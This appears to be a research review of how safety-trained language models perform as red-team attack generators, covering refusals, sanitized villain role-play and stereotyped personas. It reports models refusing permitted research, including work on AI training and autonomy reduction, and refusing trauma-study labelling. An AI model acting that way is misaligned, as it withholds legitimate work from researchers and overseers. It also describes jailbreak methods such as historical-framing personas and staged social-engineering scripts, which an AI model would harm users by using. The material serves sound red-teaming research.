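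Refusals do the most damage when they fall on the subject of a study. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) describes using language models to label themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests. They often refused passages about race and sexual activity, which the original study had set out to examine. The refusal rate barely correlated with the paper's measures of output quality, so runs with many refusals scored about as well as runs with few.

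Models can also refuse to help with research on AI itself. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and they often refused to help with research that reduces a model's autonomy or contributes directly to their own training. A generator that refuses similar requests might leave cases out of a test of whether a model accepts being retrained, though nobody seems to have checked.

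### Refusals when one model plays both sides

These studies show what models refuse, but they don't compare versions of one model, so they don't isolate safety training as the cause. An appendix to *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison. The paper's method trains a single model to play attacker and defender against itself. As attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it harder to handle correctly, and as defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier judges the exchange, and the rewards for both roles update the same parameters.

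Liu and colleagues noticed that some Llama attackers had begun to refuse. They sampled between 3,000 and 5,000 attacks per model from three points in the second half of training, and had another model count the refusals. The last column below gives the share of toxic requests in a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, that each model handled safely before self-play began.

| Starting model | Refusals as attacker | Refusal rate | Safe answers before self-play |
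|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 1,144 of 4,527 | 25.27% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusal-ablated | 339 of 4,705 | 7.21% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3 of 3,121 | 0.10% | 93.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 of 4,691 | 0.04% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5 of 4,698 | 0.11% | 89.3% |

The 25.27% and 7.21% figures come from the released and refusal-ablated versions of Llama during the same self-play training. Because both versions were undergoing that training, the drop from one figure to the other can't measure its effect, though Liu and colleagues treat the drop as a sign that the training partly corrects Llama's behavior.

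The training may well have had the opposite effect on the ablated model, which started out answering almost any toxic request and, after self-play, handled 84.6% of the OR-Bench requests safely. Learning to refuse as a defender probably taught it to refuse as an attacker too. Confirming this would require a count of its attacker refusals before training, which the table doesn't include.

Liu and colleagues attribute the refusals to strong safety alignment in the starting model, which they say can "leak" into the attacker role because the two roles share parameters. In Llama's case, they blame its known tendency to refuse too much. At least one of their Llama attackers also refused to rewrite a harmless history question about the rise of the Khmer Rouge. Another Llama run with the same random seed for choosing prompts showed no attacker refusals at the same step, so chance in training also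 plays a part. Refusals persisted even though the rewards should have discouraged them. An attacker that declined to rewrite a harmful request would normally lose the round and also lose points for abandoning the original intent.

As ordinary chatbots, the Qwen models handled toxic requests about as safely as Llama did, but as attackers they refused only roughly one time in a thousand. A developer therefore can't use a chatbot's refusal rate to predict how often the same model will refuse to write attacks. The two Llama rows are still the best evidence here that training a model to refuse makes it refuse to write attacks. However, this Llama generator shares parameters with a target that is learning to be safer, which most red-team generators don't, and an ordinary Llama generator might refuse more or less often.

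The released Llama improved as a defender despite the refusals. On one set of adversarial prompts, the share that drew a harmful answer fell from 23.7% to 9.4%. This overall score can't show whether the model improved less on the subjects its attacker had refused to write about.

### Willingness to persuade, by developer and version

A generator that plays a recruiter or a manipulator has to try to persuade. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, measures whether models will try. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduced its test, in which one model tries to change the mind of another that plays a member of the public, and a third judges whether the first really tried. The test does not measure whether the persuasion works. Many models that always refused to help directly with a harmful act would still try to persuade someone else to commit it. In that first round, even the most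 cautious model attempted persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

FAR.AI disclosed the results to the developers. Its review of its own work, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, reports that newer versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted persuasion far less often. By February 2026, the developers' models differed. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so almost every time, compared with 35% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates rose and fell across Gemini releases without a trend.

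Gemini 3 Pro's rate also depended on its reasoning setting. It was about 90% with brief reasoning and about 25% with long reasoning, while the GPT and Claude models stayed near zero with both. Removing two sentences from the instructions lowered Gemini's rate to 75%.

The fall in the GPT and Claude rates is good news for the public, but it means that an update can leave part of the grid empty for a tester who had been using one of those models to play extremists. If the developer upgrades the generator and the target at the same time, the attack success rate may fall because the target has improved or because the new generator refuses to play the recruiter. Keeping the old generator for one more round would separate the two causes. The persuasion test doesn't measure coverage, since a model with a 90% attempt rate may still play every recruiter in the same way.

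### Generators that hardly ever refuse

Some studies of safety-trained models met almost no refusals. In the 400 break-in attempts of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, any refusal ended after one follow-up request. The instructions presented the work as permitted, an approach that backfired when the students tried it. The study had no comparison runs under other instructions, so it can't show whether that framing helped.

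*PentestEval* (2025) tests how well models carry out the stages of a penetration test, a permitted break-in that looks for security holes. It recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs (0.93%) of its two most sensitive stages. It reran those cases and left the refusals out of the scores, but there were so few that this can hardly have changed the results. All six occurred in the stages where the model had to write or revise attack code, and none in the stages where it gathered and selected weaknesses.

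Both studies concern technical attacks on computer systems, a field where legitimate professionals make similar requests every day. Neither tested whether a model would play an abuser or an extremist. Some studies may also report low refusal rates because their researchers found a generator that complied. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) reports that most aligned models refuse to act as attackers, so reproducible red teaming depends on whether a compliant model is available.

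An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a given test has a problem. A rate of 1% is trivial if the refusals are scattered, but on a grid of 100 equally used cells it could mean that one cell is completely empty. The developer therefore needs the refusal rate for each cell, counting only first requests. Retrying is enough for cells where the generator refuses occasionally. If it refuses nearly everything in a cell, the developer can give that cell to people, a model from another family, or a model with its refusals removed, and the loss is then mostly time and money.

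Refusals seriously undermine a test when the software hides them by dropping or replacing the missing attacks, especially in tests of extremism or abuse, where the refused requests may be most of what the developer wanted to test. They also make comparisons between targets unreliable if the attacker refuses more often with one target than with another. A low refusal rate doesn't show that the attacks are strong, since a generator may agree to every request and still write a weaker attack than the developer asked for.

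## How aligned models play malicious characters

Suppose a developer wants to test how a chatbot responds to a controlling husband. In the developer's description, the husband claims to be worried about his wife's memory, thanks the chatbot for its patience, and waits several messages before asking for help reading her texts. The generator instead writes a husband who demands her password in the first message and insults the chatbot when it hesitates. The chatbot refuses and the judge passes it. The log then shows a complete conversation with a controlling husband, although the chatbot was never tested against the gradual approach in the description.

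This is a form of sanitization. The generator has replaced the husband's patient deceit with open hostility, so he sounds nastier than the developer asked but is a simpler character. Software can count refusals, but this conversation isn't a refusal, so the software will record it as an attack in the right cell of the grid. Someone has to compare the conversation with the description to notice that the husband is no longer deceitful.

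### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

Most of the evidence that models flatten characters in this way comes from fiction. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models and model settings on a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They started from CoSER, a dataset of scenes from well-known novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro give each character personality traits and one of four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, and level 2 is for people who are flawed but good. Level 3 is for egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and level 4 is for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Villains made up only 2.6% of the 54,591 portrayals in the full collection, so the team drew a test set of 800 characters, with 200 from each level.

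The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor portraying the named character, and that all its output must match the character's persona and tone. The prompt then gives a profile and a description of the scene, and the model continues from there. Yi and colleagues chose the acting frame to distinguish weak acting from a refusal to take part.

Other language models then rated the result. They listed every point where the character's words, actions or thoughts didn't fit the assigned traits, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score for a character is

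*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of all the severities, *D*ₘ is the largest single one, and *T* is the number of turns in which the character speaks. The *D*ₘ term adds a further penalty for the worst lapse, and the *T* term compensates characters who speak more and so have more chances to slip.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop, 0.43, is between flawed but good characters and egoists. The score drops only another 0.09 from egoists to villains, so the models' main difficulty seems to be portraying selfishness, with outright malice adding little.

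These differences are modest. One extra slip of the mildest kind lowers the score by half a point, so the whole gap between paragons and villains (0.59) is little more than one such slip per character. Speaking four fewer turns would lower the score by about as much.

The pattern held in two checks. Villains scored 2.61 when the prompt said "You are the character" and 2.60 when it said "You are playing the role of", and in both versions scores again fell most at the egoists. Seven of the models can reason in writing before they answer. Turning this reasoning on left the paragons' score at 3.23 and lowered the villains' score from 2.59 to 2.57.

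One scene shows what a poorly played villain looks like. Maeve and Erawan are manipulative ancient rulers from a fantasy series, and Erawan is also paranoid. In the original scene, Maeve takes the shape of other women to try to seduce her way into Erawan's tower, and he turns her down. When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene with reasoning on, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he flew into a rage and threatened to send her back in pieces. GLM-4.6, the model with the highest villain score, had them smile, provoke each other quietly and give little away.

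The raters deducted 5 points from Claude's version of Maeve for offering the location of a key and 3 for snarling. They deducted 4 from GLM's version for one reckless provocation. If each spoke six times, Claude's Maeve would score 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and GLM's would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.5.

Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceptive language more than ordinary aggression, which would push a model from scheming toward shouting. Assistant training could also make a model too open by itself, and this would explain the deductions about equally well. Two of the four deductions Claude received were for telling an enemy something the character would have kept secret. Maeve gave away the key, and Erawan revealed a piece of family history.

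### Doubts about safety training as the cause

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, and say it is disproportionately large in strongly aligned models. But they compared finished models that differ in size, data and every later stage of training. They didn't test any model before and after safety training, or measure how much safety training each had received. They chose the Claude family as their example of strong alignment because of its reputation.

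The scores of individual models give this explanation only weak support.

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains | Fall from paragons to villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 3.41 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 | 0.67 |
| o3 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.61 | 2.70 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 2.89 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 2.58 | 2.54 | 0.33 |
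| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.23 | 3.08 | 2.63 | 2.48 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.26 | 3.09 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| Average of all 18 | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 | 0.59 |

Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 have the two lowest villain scores, below every Claude model. Qwen3-Max plays characters poorly in general, with a paragon score far below average and a smaller drop from paragon to villain than most models. DeepSeek-V3 plays paragons well but has the largest drop of all 18 models. The Claude models drop somewhat more than average, so their safety training may have some effect, but a ranking by villain score doesn't isolate it.

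The results for individual traits raise another doubt. Negative traits drew an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.16 for positive ones, as expected from safety training. But paragons described as "Loyal" had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly higher than the 3.39 for manipulative villains. Among the villains, "Loyal" had a penalty of 3.74, higher than "Hypocritical" (3.55) or "Deceitful" (3.54), though only 23 villains had the trait. No developer trains a model to avoid loyalty, so perhaps loyalty and manipulation are hard to play for the same reason, since both depend on commitments that a character keeps up over a whole scene and seldom states.

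The raters could also have caused part of the decline. A good manipulator is often charming, and a rater looking for signs of manipulation may mark the charm as out of character, which would penalize the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. Having the same raters score the novelists' own dialogue would show whether villains lose points even when a person wrote them.

The conference version of *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores and the explanation but drops the tables of individual traits, including the figures for "Loyal". It adds that the results may not extend beyond literary scenes, and that the study was mainly in English and covered a limited set of models.

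### A comparison before and after preference training

A second team, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), later found the same gap in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* and compared one model at several stages of training. They prepared profiles of 211 characters, about half from well-known films, series and games and the rest newly invented. GPT-4o sorted them into 106 moral and 105 immoral characters. Five open-weight models played them, first in interviews and then in 18-turn scenes with three characters.

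Every model scored lower when playing immoral characters. In the interviews, which used a five-point scale, the gap was 0.20 to 0.35. In the longer scenes, which used CoSER's own scoring, the models averaged roughly 19 to 45, and scenes with mostly immoral characters scored 5.9 to 9.2 points lower. GPT-4o did the main scoring, but three people also rated some of the outputs on a five-point scale. In the longer scenes, they gave Qwen3-8B 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones, and Mistral Small 3.63 and 3.39. Only one person rated each output, but these ratings make it less likely that the gap is only an artifact of using models as judges.

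To check that immorality itself lowers the score, Jun and colleagues had a model rewrite moral characters as immoral ones and the reverse. With Qwen3-235B, moral characters fell from 38.06 to 15.89 after the rewrite, while immoral ones rose from 29.66 to 33.13. The characters rewritten as immoral scored far lower than the originally immoral ones, so the rewriting itself probably caused some of the drop. A smaller edit, which changed only the statement of a character's moral principles, is more informative. It lowered the score from 38.06 to 26.51.

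Scores stayed fairly steady as more characters had unpleasant personality traits, but fell steeply as more had immoral goals and principles. A model can apparently give a character a cold manner and still fail to make him pursue his goals.

The comparison across training stages used OLMo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its intermediate versions. The first version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The second had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The third had further training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

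| Stage | Fidelity, moral characters | Fidelity, immoral characters | Story quality, immoral characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 26.66 |
| After DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 39.95 |
| After training on checkable tasks | 15.24 | 7.58 | 42.72 |

Before DPO, the fidelity gap between moral and immoral characters was small and not statistically significant. DPO nearly halved fidelity for the immoral characters and slightly raised it for the moral ones, and the last stage recovered very little of the loss. Over the same stages, the stories with immoral characters became much better as stories. A developer who read only the transcripts would probably think the later model played villains better.

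### What the preference training contained

Jun and colleagues call this stage alignment, but it mainly trained the model to answer as a more capable assistant would, rather than to be safe. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes OLMo 3's preference data. In 125,000 pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. In another 125,000, a GPT model judged which answer was better. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

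The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists the preference prompts for a sibling model trained to reason at length. About 12,000 of the 200,000 prompts, or 6%, concerned safety. Most of those safety prompts came from the supervised fine-tuning data, so the "before" version in the table had very likely already had some safety training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) found that training on this family of preference data made a model easier to jailbreak.

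Agreeableness may explain the loss better. In a smaller OLMo 3 model, the rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with a mistaken user, more than doubled after DPO. A model that has learned to please its user may stay agreeable when it plays a character who is supposed to exploit someone. Safety training could still be a factor, because the Qwen model that wrote many of the preferred answers had itself been post-trained and could have passed on some of its caution.

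Separating the two requires training the same model with and without safety data. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* for a different task, summarizing documents whether or not the model agreed with them. Each document had two versions, one making a claim the model accepts and one making the opposite claim. The team measured how much less often the model summarized the second version faithfully.

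They found a behavior similar to sanitization in Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI. On safety topics, the 70-billion-parameter version reversed the document's claim without saying so in 6.2% of summaries after supervised fine-tuning and 46.9% after DPO. The models they tested seldom reversed the claims in real posts containing health misinformation and more often softened them.

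Zahraei and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) twice, once with the usual data and once without the safety data. After DPO, the model trained without safety data was 7.5 percentage points more faithful on safety topics. But across all topics, the gap between accepted and disputed claims shrank only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, partly because the model became slightly less faithful on factual and mathematical documents.

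Safety data therefore caused some of the distortion on the subjects it covers, but a large gap remained without it. If role-play works the same way, a helpful-only generator would recover some of the villains lost to safety training but still play many villains too openly. However, writing a summary is quite different from playing a part, and Zahraei and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to dialogue.

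### Newer models and newer tests

Newer models in these studies play villains better than older ones do, but still not as well as they play moral characters. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 35.60 in scenes with mostly immoral characters, slightly more than Mistral Small scored with mostly moral ones. It also had the largest gap between moral and immoral characters of the five models in Jun and colleagues' study, because its scores for moral characters had improved even more. No published results on either benchmark appear to include the leading models of late 2026, so how well they play villains is unknown.

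Some of the lost ability can be recovered without retraining. Jun and colleagues ran the model twice for each word, once with the full profile and once with the immoral entries removed, and exaggerated the difference:

*z* = *z*(full) + α(*z*(full) − *z*(cleaned))

Here *z* is the list of scores from which the model picks its next word, and α (set to 1) controls the strength of the effect. On Qwen3-8B, the method raised fidelity for immoral characters from 6.39 to 14.38, while telling the model to stay in character helped much less. The method didn't change the model's parameters, so Qwen3-8B already had the ability to play these characters better than it normally did. The method needs access to the scores in *z*, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually lack for commercial ones.

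A newer test, *RoleFUZZER* (2026), includes a hostile game character who must stay threatening and contemptuous, dropping the act only if the player gives a real sign of distress. One failure it checks for is the character turning back into a helpful assistant. However, the test rewards menace, so a generator that shouts throughout could do well.

Model-written fiction tends to be simple in other ways too. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found that characters in stories by models were more stylized than those in stories by people, and more likely to reach a definite conclusion. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that relationships in model-written science fiction were more positive than in human-written stories, and that hostile relationships formed sparser networks. Neither result separates safety training from other causes,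 but both suggest that the trouble models have with villains is part of a wider problem with how they write characters.

### What a red-team test would miss

If generators behave this way in red teaming, they will produce too many threats, insults and blunt demands. Tests will have too few users who invent an innocent reason for a request, pretend to care about the person they mean to harm, or ask for small favors first and work up. A chatbot is probably better at resisting openly hostile users than friendly, deceptive ones. If so, the test would make it look safer than it is.

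Models' weakness at playing egoists may matter more than their weakness at playing villains, because few people who misuse a chatbot want to cause chaos. Many more want to cheat an insurer or lie to win a custody dispute, and they behave pleasantly while doing it.

A generator that rushes the scam could miss much of how real fraud works. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes romance scams that spend a long stage building emotional trust before the theft. Insiders say the final stage depends on improvising, reading emotional cues closely and responding to resistance as it arises. By contrast, *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) is a red-teaming study in which models play both scammer and victim. It acknowledges that its simulations mostly represent short to medium-length exchanges, and it uses a single generic victim.

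Developers may even select for the wrong style. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) compares several companies' models as scammers and describes OpenAI's as more aggressive and assertive, which it treats as great for the part. The prompt told the scammer to create urgency and keep asking for information, which probably encouraged some of this. But developers who treat aggression as a sign of a good scammer won't notice that patient scammers are missing.

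Fiction is only indirect evidence of how well these models simulate malicious users. Novels have to show readers what a character is like, so a model trained on many of them may make a villain's malice obvious. A simulated user writes only to the target, with no reader who needs to be shown that malice. The raters in these studies also scored whether a character matched a list of traits, not whether he deceived anyone. But being asked to act may have made the models more willing to express malice than they would be when writing realistic messages to a chatbot. The problem in red teaming could therefore be smaller or larger than the fiction scores suggest.

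Developers can reduce the risk by writing out the tactics themselves. In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), each attacker's instructions include an assumed identity and an attack plan. The conversation must go through four phases: building trust, introducing the topic, raising the pressure and leaving. The attacker can change tactics, for example by switching from urgency to emotional pressure after a rejection. A plan like this gives a reviewer specific things to check, such as how many turns passed before the first demand and whether the attacker had given the target any reason for trust by then. The generator could still act the part badly, for example by rushing through the trust-building in one polite sentence.

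## Assigned identities and stereotypes

Red-teamers can vary attacks with less work by varying the attacker instead of writing out every tactic. In a persona prompt, they describe a person, such as a 34-year-old mother of two who plans meals with a chatbot, and tell the generator to write as that person would. They hope that the mother and a political consultant will want different things from a chatbot and ask for them differently, so that a hundred descriptions produce something close to a hundred different attackers.

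The prompt doesn't change the generator's parameters, though. A few lines leave out nearly everything about a person, and the generator fills in the rest with whatever its training linked to those words. If it has linked yoga instructors mainly with herbal remedies, prompting it to play a thousand yoga instructors will mostly produce questions about herbal remedies.

### The PersonaTeaming experiments

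RainbowPlus has a model rewrite harmful requests from HarmBench, each time for a given kind of harm and style of attack. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to this method, so that the model also wrote as a particular person. GPT-4o was generator, target and judge, and each version of the method ran for 200 rounds of ten rewrites. The 2026 paper, *PersonaTeaming*, kept GPT-4o as generator and judge but used six targets from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Its figures for GPT-4o as target are identical to the earlier ones, so it adds five targets without repeating the first experiment.

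The team wrote four personas by hand. Two were expert red-teamers, a political strategist and a revisionist historian, described by their career, useful skills and motive. The other two were ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, described by their age, race, religion, politics, wealth and daily habits. In other versions, GPT-4o invented a new persona to suit the request, rated how well the new and current personas fitted the request from 0 to 1, and kept the higher-rated one.

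Diversity in the table is 1 − self-BLEU, the measure of repeated wording, calculated here on single words.

| Persona | Success, GPT-4o | Diversity, GPT-4o | Success, six targets | Diversity, six targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 11% | 0.61 | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21.0% | 0.553 |
| Revisionist historian | 28% | 0.51 | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14.3% | 0.565 |
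| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historian had the highest success rate in both papers. The two fixed ordinary users did slightly better than the baseline against GPT-4o and slightly worse across all six targets. Differences that small may well be due to chance, because rewrites from the same round tended to succeed or fail together. If each baseline attack on GPT-4o had independently had an 11% chance of success, about 69% of rounds would have contained a success, but only 44% did.

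A fixed expert can both raise success and lower diversity because every attack reuses whatever that expert does well. The historian set requests in earlier eras, which Deng and colleagues think helped them get past GPT-4o's safety training. But 2,000 prompts by one historian share a lot of vocabulary, which lowers the diversity score. Generated experts avoid this because the persona keeps changing. Deng and colleagues counted 200 distinct personas in their run. The success rate was between those of the two fixed experts, and they suggest that it reflects an average over stronger and weaker personas.

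The experts' advantage may have little to do with who they are. The strategist's description includes a talent for psychological manipulation, while the mother's mentions budgeting and parenting podcasts, so the experts' prompts partly instruct the generator to attack harder. *PersonaTeaming* similarly suggests that stated motives drive success, while details of age, work and family drive variety. Testing this would require giving the mother the strategist's motives, which neither paper did.

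The mother's own contribution is also hard to isolate. Both papers list the ten terms most characteristic of her successful prompts and highlight "homemade" and "mom discreetly". Six of the other eight, including "1920s" and "prohibition era", are historical, and RainbowPlus already had a historical attack style, so much of her success may have come from that style. When the team removed RainbowPlus's categories and styles and relied on generated ordinary users alone, average success fell to 14.2% and diversity to 0.535, both below the baseline. Against one Qwen model, the rewrites barely differed from the original requests.

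Both papers warn that personas "can at times be fairly stereotypical." One of the 11 practitioners who tried the method for *PersonaTeaming* said most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group instead of members speaking for themselves. The selection step may add more stereotypes. GPT-4o keeps whichever persona it judges better suited to a harmful request, so it will probably choose a chemist over a florist when the request concerns explosives, leaving florists out of the test. Neither paper compared the personas' prompts with prompts by real mothers or yoga instructors, and Deng and colleagues say they didn't design the method to imitate such people realistically.

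### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines caricature in a way that a program can check. A simulation of someone from a group is a caricature if its outputs are easy to tell apart from those for an unspecified person and exaggerate the group's supposed traits at the expense of the topic.

The researchers had GPT-4 write forum comments and interview answers as 15 personas, with 100 outputs for each combination of persona and topic. For the first condition, they trained a classifier to distinguish, for example, a Hispanic person's comments on health from comments by "a person". In the interviews, average accuracy was above 0.95 for every persona, where chance is 0.5. High accuracy alone isn't a fault, since people's views on some subjects differ by group.

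For the second condition, they found the words that set the persona's outputs on no particular topic apart from the default person's outputs on the topic. These words define a direction in the embedding space that runs from topic to persona. If *s* is the average similarity of a set of outputs to that direction, then

exaggeration = (*s*(persona on topic) − *s*(default on topic)) / (*s*(persona, no topic) − *s*(default on topic))

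A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means the answer is as much about the persona's identity as it would be with no topic given. When asked about computers and electronics, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote about identity and activism, while its default persona wrote about computers.

In the forum comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad, uncontroversial topics such as health than for specific ones. The second result is mildly good news for red teaming, where a scenario usually gives the user a specific problem. But the measure misses some stereotypes. For example, simulated women scored low, even though one of them, given no topic, wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner.

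### Groups whose members all sound alike

Cheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 only with itself. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would, so the team could check which answers the models' responses resembled.

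When the models were asked what life is like for people with impaired vision, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons (six measures on each of four models). The count was 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it said it couldn't fully see the images of crowds at the border. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

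The models also gave less varied answers than real group members did on nearly every measure. Simulated nonbinary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while a real participant described using both "he" and "they". Increasing the randomness didn't solve the problem, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

In a chatbot test with such users, many blind users would keep mentioning their blindness, and few would simply want help with a tax form. If the chatbot gives worse answers when a user mentions a disability only once, in passing, the test will probably miss that.

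Adding detail to the description helps less than one might expect. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from hobbies to criminal record, and had them take a personality test that 2,058 Americans had also taken. The team drew a small region around each real person's answers. The share of regions that contained at least one simulated person ranged from 6% to 80%. Going from 50 personas to 1,100 raised the share only a little, as would happen if the models never produced some patterns of answers.

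The models that followed their descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated them most. For each trait, Xiao and colleagues took the gap between personas described as high and low and divided it by the spread within each group. Differences between groups of real people are usually 0.1 to 0.5 on this scale, and 2 counts as huge. Every model with a fidelity score above 0.9 had an average gap above 6, and one reached 13.7. A large gap was bound to appear because the personas had opposite instructions, but at 6 the two groups hardly overlap.

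When the personas introduced themselves, 89% stated their gender and 86% their country, but only 30% stated their age and 23% their social class. These figures come from a keyword search, which would miss a persona who conveyed class by describing a neighborhood. Still, a developer who reads a few introductions may notice the mix of nationalities and overlook that hardly any of the personas sound poor.

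An assigned identity doesn't always have a strong effect on a model's answers. On moral dilemmas, a persona's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers across eight models. Most of the models were small, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) covers larger models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3. When the models were given a demographic profile, six of seven understated the variation within groups and five exaggerated the differences between them. When the persona came from earlier conversation instead, the exaggeration disappeared in five of the seven. This suggests that a generator may imitate a 74-year-old retired man better when given some of his messages than when given only his age, sex and employment status.

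Developers who only want variety may not need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues also prompted the models with political leanings, personality types, star signs and short personal descriptions with details such as a cat named George. Demographic labels weren't necessary for the widest range of answers on any of the four models. The short personal descriptions usually produced the widest range, though star signs and personality types did well on one model. Developers who want to know whether the chatbot treats certain groups worse still need to indicate the group, but names may work better than labels. Giving the models a typical name instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman" often brought the answers closer to what members of the group had written.

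### How a stereotyped set can look varied

In an invented example, a bank tests whether its chatbot will help people falsify their income on a loan application. The generator plays 20 pensioners, 20 students, 20 farmers and 20 single parents. It can press the chatbot in four ways: feigning confusion, joking, threatening to complain and pleading hardship.

In the stereotyped set, all pensioners feign confusion, all students joke, all farmers threaten and all single parents plead. In the mixed set, five people from each group use each approach. A grid of the four groups against the four approaches has 16 cells. The stereotyped set fills 4 of them (25% coverage), and the mixed set fills all 16.

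Suppose two messages from the same group with the same approach are 0.2 apart in the embedding space. A difference in group adds 0.2, because pensioners mention pensions and students mention exams, and a difference in approach adds 0.4. Each set has 3,160 pairs of messages. In both sets, 2,400 pairs differ in group and 2,400 differ in approach, so the average distance in both is

0.2 + (2,400/3,160) × (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.66

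The score is the same because it depends only on how many people belong to each group and how many use each approach, not on which groups use which approaches. If the chatbot gives in only to pensioners who joke, the stereotyped set can never reveal that weakness, however varied it looks.

Averaging the distances only over pairs within the same group reveals the problem. This within-group average is 0.20 for the stereotyped set and about 0.52 for the mixed one. Developers could report it beside the overall average with little extra work, since they have already computed the distances.

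### Which stage of training is responsible

Wang and colleagues trace both of their findings to pretraining. They argue that outsiders often write the text that names a group, while members seldom mention their identity when they write. They also argue that pretraining rewards a model for the most likely wording, which erases minority views within a group.

The second argument is doubtful. Pretraining penalizes a model according to the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 70% of nonbinary writers say one thing and 30% another, a model that predicts only the first is penalized heavily on the other 30%. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) makes this case at length, arguing that a base model is a mixture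 of all the people who might have written the text so far, and that later training replaces the mixture with one assistant's voice. Wang and colleagues tested no base models, so we can't tell from their results whether the flattening existed before assistant training.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had gone through assistant training and whatever safety training came with it. Each model continued real conversations, writing as the human user. On Reddit threads, every base model wrote more varied continuations than its tuned version.

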